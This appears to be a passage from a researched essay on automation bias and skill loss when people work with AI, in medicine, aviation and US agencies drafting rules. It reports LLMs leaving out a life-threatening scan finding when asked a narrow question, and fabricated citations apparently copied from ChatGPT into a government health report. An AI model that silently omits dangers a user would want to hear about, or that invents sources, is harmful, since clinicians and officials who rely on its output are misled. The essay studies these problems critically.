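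The 7% is much smaller than Dratsch's results, partly because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all readings, including those in which the AI was right. Dratsch's radiologists gave a wrong category after a wrong suggestion in about 22% of the 40 test readings, though some of those readings would have been wrong anyway. Chance also affects the pathology figure, because estimates made by eye vary from day to day. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the line regardless.

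Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by treating each expert's final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's prediction

The weight w measures how far an expert moves from her own estimate towards the AI's, from 0 if she ignores the AI to 1 if she adopts its answer. The weight on the AI was 0.44, nearly as large as the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate. Suppose an expert correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI predicts 40%. She would settle on about 29%. Relying on that figure, the laboratory sequences a sample with too few tumour cells and may wrongly report that there is no mutation. The expert could still honestly say that she had used her own judgement, because she never adopted the AI's answer.

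Moving towards advice can be rational, since averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues cite an argument that giving advice about half the weight is sensible when it is independent and given in good faith. Worryingly, the experts also moved towards inaccurate predictions, though less than towards accurate ones. They could therefore partly tell the difference, but not well enough to disregard the bad advice.

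### Doctors advised by language models

A language model can offer a diagnosis and give reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

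Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three where the advice contained planted errors, physicians who received it scored about 28 points lower on those three.

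Training didn't make the physicians in this trial immune to bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, no untrained physicians took part, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless. Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial also compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working without AI.

A later trial suggests that physicians can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small.

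Doctors also ignore good advice. Sánchez reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians used it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

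Sánchez suggests a reason doctors might accept bad diagnoses and also fail to benefit from good ones. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one. If she can't do that reliably, she can't tell when to change her mind. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results better than the idea that doctors simply trust AI too much.

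### Nurses and a misleading risk score

The clearest evidence that wrong advice can displace a correct judgement comes from an experiment with nurses, because it included cases judged without AI. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe the experiment, which they had published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants worked under four conditions:

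- without AI
- with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants scored well when they showed high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages depend on how the researchers scored performance, so the pattern is more informative than the exact size. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. When participants saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

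The annotations might have exposed a bad prediction by drawing attention to the patient's actual condition, but they hardly helped. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the software.

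Most of the participants were undergraduates, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced intensive-care nurses. The researchers also deliberately included cases in which the algorithm did badly. Whether such a tool does more good than harm on a real ward depends on how often those cases occur.

### Missing what the AI did not mark

The wrong advice discussed so far made false statements. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured omission errors, in which people miss something because the AI failed to flag it. Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes.

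In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the share of cancers the median reader detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

In another 14 cases, the tool marked something as suspicious in a woman who did not have cancer. With AI, the share of these women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Dratsch's experiment would suggest the opposite, and the form of the advice may explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished conclusion, whereas Taib's readers saw marked regions with suspicion scores from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the tool marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did so with AI, perhaps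 because the low scores reassured them.

Some readers probably looked at a cancer the tool had missed and judged it harmless because it was not marked. In the eye-tracking data for these cases, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That is about 6% fewer, which seems too small a change to fully account for a drop of 32 percentage points.

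Only ten readers took part, and the tool was wrong in nearly half of the cases, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers a screening service would miss. Every reader also worked without AI first, so it is harder to rule out that the second reading itself affected the results.

Still, omissions are probably harder to catch than false alarms. The reader can examine a wrongly marked spot and reject the mark, but if the AI has marked nothing, she has to search the whole image, which is the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

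Searching the unmarked images also rarely finds anything. In an invented example, six of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI marks the images of five of them and of 50 healthy women. One in 11 marked images shows a cancer, compared with one in 945 unmarked images. A reader who fully searches every unmarked image will almost always find that the AI was right, and readers tend to miss targets this rare even without software. If the reader misses the cancer, she may not find out until months or years later, when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

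### How a narrow question hides a serious finding

An AI system may fail to report a danger because it did not detect it, but a language model may also leave out a danger it can identify, because the user asked about something else. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, and the scan findings also describe a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and can quickly kill the patient. The model may write a thorough account of the nodule without mentioning the collapsed lung.

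In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models the same 64 written radiology scenarios with different instructions. Each scenario contained a nodule and a dangerous finding. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

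Shin calls the difference between the open and narrow results the inattentional gap, after people's tendency to overlook things outside their task. In one study Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were asked whether the patient had melanoma.

It is fair to say that the models merely followed instructions when those instructions forbade mentioning anything else. That defence is much weaker when a doctor asks for help working up a nodule, since the doctor would surely want to hear about a collapsed lung. A better reason for caution is that Shin built the scenarios from templates and the models are no longer the newest. The gap also varied widely among the seven models in the full study, and one flagship model reliably reported dangers despite narrow instructions, so hospitals would need to test the model they use.

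An AI answer that omits a finding is hard to check because every sentence in it may be correct. The person checking it could verify each statement about a nodule and still not learn about a collapsed lung unless she went back to the scan findings.

### Experience, time pressure and fluent wording

Experience protects people against some wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. In the pathology experiment, experts with longer careers also relied less on the AI.

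Only five radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were very experienced, and they still accepted many wrong suggestions. The readers in Taib's study had a median of 14 years' experience and missed cancers that they had found without AI. Experience may help most when the AI marks a specific spot that the reader can inspect and reject. It can't help a reader who doesn't look again or who takes the absence of a mark as evidence that the image is normal.

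Less experienced readers may also have the most to gain from AI. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts the eye-tracking result with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. A hospital without specialists has a strong reason to buy such a tool, but its staff may be less able to notice when the tool is wrong.

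The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, experts crossed to the wrong side of the 25% line in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. When they did cross, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The weight they gave to the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether people rely more or less on automation when they are short of time. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of a long list of waiting patients, and 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out a modest effect.

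AI can add to the time pressure. AuntMinnie reports that readers in Taib's study took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. A service that adopts the tool to save time could therefore leave its readers with less time for the unmarked images.

Fluent explanations may make wrong advice more persuasive. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help compared with no explanation. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians tend to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it as their own.

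Neither result isolates the effect of fluency, because neither study gave people the same wrong advice in both polished and plain wording. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment, also led by Gaube, in which incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no written argument, and when that category was wrong, most of their answers were wrong too.

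## How skills fade when AI does the work

Rejecting wrong advice takes skill, and Bainbridge expected people to lose that skill once a machine did the work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by over-relying on AI. The most direct evidence on whether they are right comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals already count how often each doctor finds something. In transport, it comes from airline pilots, who have supervised autopilots for decades.

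### Why people may do worse without the aid

Suppose a hospital's AI breaks down for a day, and a doctor finds fewer tumours that day than she did before the hospital bought the AI. The hospital's records would fit at least four explanations equally well.

| Explanation | What happened | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | She could once find small tumours unaided but no longer can | She does badly even when she tries hard, and recovers only with practice |
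| Reduced effort | She still can, but she is used to software pointing them out and searches less | She does well again as soon as she knows someone is testing her |
| Skill never learned | She trained with the software and never had to search alone | She does worse than equally experienced colleagues who trained without it |
| Skill learned wrongly | She learned to watch for the software's marks instead of searching the tissue | She looks in the wrong places or keeps missing certain kinds of tumour |

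To separate lost ability from reduced effort, researchers would have to randomise doctors, not just patients, to work with or without AI for some months. Every doctor would take the same test before and after, using recorded examinations with known tumours, so that a change in patients couldn't affect the scores. The researchers would also track how well doctors detected tumours without AI in their ordinary work. Doctors who did worse at work but just as well on the test would have reduced their effort, while doctors who did worse on both would probably have lost ability. The study would need the group without AI because doctors' performance also changes for other reasons.

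The other two explanations mostly concern beginners. To check these explanations, researchers would have to randomise trainees at the start, test them without AI at the end, and track their eye movements to learn how they search. The colonoscopy studies published in 2025 and 2026 each use only part of this design.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon and inspects the lining as she withdraws it. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients are less likely to develop or die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy if their endoscopist has a high rate. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*,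 think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully the endoscopist inspects the lining. If so, software that raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas may not prevent many cancers, but a drop in an endoscopist's rate without the software is still a bad sign, because it suggests she is inspecting the lining less carefully.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a drop in endoscopists' unaided performance at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at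 each centre after the introduction, to allow time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

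The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. The drop in detection therefore seems to have been mostly among less dangerous growths, though these numbers are too small to rule out a change in how often serious ones were found.

Budzyń and colleagues mainly describe reduced effort, although their paper's title refers to "deskilling". They suppose that regular AI use left clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it.

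### Whether AI caused the drop

The patients before and after were different people, so endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas later because those patients had fewer. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, but age can't explain much of the drop. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole drop. Judging by the medians, the shift was probably far smaller. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas.

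Differences that the researchers couldn't measure are harder to rule out. For 37% of patients, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera. Shorter inspections could explain lower detection and would have been good evidence of reduced effort.

Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening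 programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the endoscopists may have been no busier overall. But patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have distorted the result.

Detection rates on days with AI offer a rough check on whether only unaided work had got worse. If so, detection on those days should have been at least as high as the original 28.4%, because such software usually raises detection in randomised trials. It was 25.3%, though that gap could be due to chance. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI because patients had fewer adenomas, or because endoscopists searched less carefully all the time and the software made up some of the difference on AI days.

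The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

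Loss of skill seems the least likely explanation. Osmani doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months. They had also kept practising it, since 47% of the colonoscopies after AI was introduced were done without it. Effort can fall much faster than skill, and Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

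In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can rely on software to mark polyps may give less attention to scanning each frame and more to exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding how to treat a growth. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is reasonable in principle, but the Polish results contain no evidence that the endoscopists did anything else better.

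In their published reply, the Polish researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also repeated the suggestion that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI weakens endoscopists' unaided work, comparing the same endoscopists with and without it will make it look more helpful than it is. In Poland, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than before AI was introduced. Zhou replied that the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

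### The Japanese study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. From January 2021 to December 2023, one hospital had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers excluded 13,245 of 18,962 patients, including emergency cases, people with known polyps and anyone examined by a novice. They matched patients examined with AI to patients examined without it on characteristics that affect detection, such as age and sex, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

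The researchers divided the endoscopists into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, and low detectors, who had found them in fewer. They scored colonoscopies with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether an endoscopist's results are drifting above or below an acceptable standard. When working without AI, high detectors improved over the three years, while low detectors showed no significant change.

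*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract of the same study, reports that the low detectors' scores stayed between the acceptable and unacceptable limits. Their performance was therefore neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

Over three years, endoscopists could also improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped to reveal this, but the endoscopists worked both with and without it throughout. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls the findings robust but notes that they come from a single centre and that some of the researchers developed the AI system. It also wrongly describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

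Henry and East raised a different objection. They accepted that the patient groups were well matched, but noticed that endoscopists found more serious growths without AI than with it. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look severely abnormal, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. They suggested that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths.

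In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small, at 31 cancers compared with 16. The cancers also averaged 20.6 mm across, so endoscopists would hardly need AI to see them. The researchers thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

The percentages exaggerate the difference. Thirty-one cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, not 1.8%, so the figures appear to be shares of all the growths found. AI helps endoscopists find more small growths, which lowers the share of serious ones even if nobody misses any. Per patient, the gap in high-grade adenomas almost disappears, with 79 found without AI and 72 with it. The gap in cancers remains and deserves a follow-up, but it concerns what happens while AI is on, so it doesn't show whether endoscopists lost skill.

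### What could reconcile the results

Unlike the other two studies, a Norwegian trial measured unaided work after the AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

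| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked unaided | Before AI, and on alternate days in the first months of its use | Alongside AI use over three years | Before AI, and after its removal |
| What counted | Adenomas of any size | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | Held steady or improved | No significant change |

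Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary. An endoscopist who had the software yesterday and will have it tomorrow may search today as though it were on, and this habit could fade once the software is gone. That would explain the difference between Poland and Norway. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided work did not get worse. Perhaps they had time to adjust, whereas the Polish study covered only the first few months.

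Polyp size may matter too. Polish endoscopists found a steady number of advanced adenomas, which suggests that the ones they missed were mainly tiny. If so, counting only polyps of at least 5 mm would leave out most of the change.

The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss of skill. After AI was removed, the odds ratio for detection among experienced endoscopists was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

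It is also possible that AI had nothing to do with the Polish drop. Sánchez classes the study as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. A temporary fall in effort, a change in patients, or both fits the three studies better than a lasting loss of ability. Yuichi Mori is an author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference abstract, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers. He told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

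### Trainees who learn with AI

Experienced endoscopists learned to search for polyps before the software existed, but trainees who start with it may not learn to search unaided. In the same correspondence as van de Sande's letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees could learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and they more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. The experiment does not show whether endoscopists keep searching this way when the AI is off.

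The Norwegian trial gives little evidence that using AI made beginners better or worse at finding polyps on their own. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. But the mix of patients had changed by then, and after adjustment the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. Some of the endoscopists also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

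A second Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found a benefit from training with AI. It compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. They also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent alerts may have taught trainees to inspect more thoroughly. The result is encouraging, but with only three endoscopists in each group, the AI-trained ones may have been better regardless of how they trained, and the large number of patients (6,000) doesn't rule that out.

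The clearest evidence that using AI can keep people from learning skills comes from programming. Lenharo describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check an assistant's work. However, a single coding task is very different from a medical apprenticeship, and an endoscopist's software marks a spot but does not do the examination for her.

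### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, at levels of automation ranging from full autopilot to flying by hand with only raw instrument readings. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

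This pattern makes sense. A pilot who watches an autopilot still practises reading her instruments, but she doesn't have to work out her position because the map display shows it. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills better if they stay actively engaged while supervising. Losing these skills weakens oversight, since a pilot needs them to notice when the automation is taking her to the wrong place.

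The experiment compared levels of automation and did not follow pilots over their careers, so it can't show how well they once tracked their position. NASA slides on pilot skills treat atrophied skills and skills that pilots never really acquired as separate causes of accidents. The co-pilots of Air France 447 lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had much of that skill.

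Manual flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from raw instrument readings. Recent practice predicted the pilots' precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The researchers were particularly concerned about long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casner's result, because Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter operationally, and a pilot can become less precise without making one.

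Pilots may not realise their flying has become worse, in which case they have little reason to ask for more practice. In an experiment described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

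Pilots may also have reasons to avoid flying by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* cites restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. The survey largely reports opinions rather than measured skill. A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying, according to Massy-Beresford and Broderick in *ICAO Study*. The group blamed insufficient training and guidance.

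Drivers have given up a mental task similar to the one Casner's pilots found hard. Lenharo notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their own way. Losing that ability rarely endangers a driver, who can pull over and check a map, but a pilot whose map display fails has to keep flying while she works out where she is.

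## Agencies that draft safety rules and health guidance with AI

Officials have time to check an AI draft against its sources, so oversight should be easier for them than for pilots. Yet the US health department has twice published documents that cite studies nobody can find.

### From evidence to a published rule

Suppose the US Department of Transportation wants to change how often companies must inspect gas pipelines. Engineers gather accident records, studies and cost figures. A rule writer drafts the regulatory text, which companies must obey, and a preamble explaining why the department chose it. Engineers check the technical claims, and lawyers check whether Congress authorized the rule and whether the explanation would survive in court. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the more important rules. The department then publishes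 the proposal, takes public comments and responds to them before it issues a final rule.

Agencies usually publish reports and grant notices without a public comment period, so outsiders may not see an error until the agency has begun to act on it.

A language model can produce a draft in minutes, but checking it takes as long as before, and may take longer because writing a draft by hand also catches errors. A rule writer who has to summarise a study must open it, and she may discover that it concerns a different kind of pipe than the rule covers. If a model writes the summary, perhaps nobody opens the study before the review, and the reviewer may assume that somebody already has.

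A hypothetical team spends 60 days drafting each rule and 40 days checking it. If a model cuts the drafting time to almost nothing, the team can produce about two and a half times as many rules and still spend 40 days checking each one. If managers want five times as many, the team has only about 20 days to check each rule. Reviewers will then probably catch a smaller share of the errors, even though the model is no less accurate.

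A finished draft can also narrow what reviewers look for. If the pipeline draft proposes an inspection every seven years, reviewers will probably discuss whether seven is the right number and look up the studies behind it. They are less likely to ask whether old pipes need a separate rule, because the draft doesn't mention one. Radiologists face a similar problem when software has marked nothing on an image. The experiments on this involved clinicians, so applying them to rule writers is an inference. Drafts by people must have some of the same effect, but a human drafter can say which options she considered and why she dropped them.

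### The Transportation Department's Gemini plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write rules with a version of Google's Gemini. The report relies on department records and interviews with six staff members. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 30 days. He thought this was possible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. Complex rules can otherwise take months or years to write and revise.

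At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, one employee recalled. Staff would do the rest, including catching the model's errors. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

Officials gave speed as the main reason. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department did not need perfect or even very good rules, only ones that were "good enough", and added, "We're flooding the zone." The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". That view is worrying because US law requires agencies to have reasons for their rules, and the preamble is where they explain them.

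Drafting a rule in 20 minutes would leave nearly all of the 30 days for checking. That might be enough for a simple rule, but it is much less likely to be enough if the department produces many rules at once. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said the loss of experts across government made the plan especially problematic.

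Staff objected that rule writing requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The demonstration supported some of these doubts. One staff member said that when the presenter asked Gemini for a proposed rule, it produced a document that looked like one but appeared to lack the regulatory text. An experienced rule writer would notice that immediately, but would find a missing exemption harder to notice.

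The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions, and several details come from staff members' memories. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the government in this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". But a staff member briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which it had not yet published.

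Since January, critics of AI in federal rulemaking have focused on whether agencies can defend the results. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026). An official can't justify the department's choice of seven years by saying that Gemini suggested it.

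### The MAHA report

In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited did not exist. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counted four nonexistent papers and three real ones whose findings the report misdescribed. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, put the number of nonexistent papers at seven in *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. Newspapers also found wrong authors, wrong journals and inaccurate summaries.

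The report had 522 footnotes, which helps explain how a reviewer could miss the false ones. If seven were false, a reviewer who checked ten at random would have had an 87% chance of finding none of them, and would have had to check about 180 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The false references also looked real, with the correct format, respectable journals and realistic DOIs (the permanent codes that link to a paper).

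The Washington Post found fairly strong evidence that someone had used AI. Some of the web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output and which a person is unlikely to type by accident. This suggests that somebody copied at least those references from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report's argument or produced every false citation.

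The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said that they did not negate the substance of the report. A formatting error can break a link, but it can't produce a made-up title and list of authors. When asked whether the commission had used AI, Leavitt referred the question to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero.

The government then replaced the false citations in an updated version, and what happened to the claims varied:

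| Original claim | Updated version |
|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Cites a real report with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Advertising of antidepressants for teenagers led to "inappropriate parental requests" | Makes a weaker claim about greater drug use, citing a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases were "overprescribed" | Says that there is evidence of overprescription of oral steroids for mild asthma, without figures |

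The claim about anxiety was roughly right, so a false citation does not prove that the sentence it supports is false. But whoever fixed the citations seems to have started from the sentences and looked for sources to fit them. Someone who works in that order may never find the studies that contradict those sentences.

### The teen pregnancy ruling

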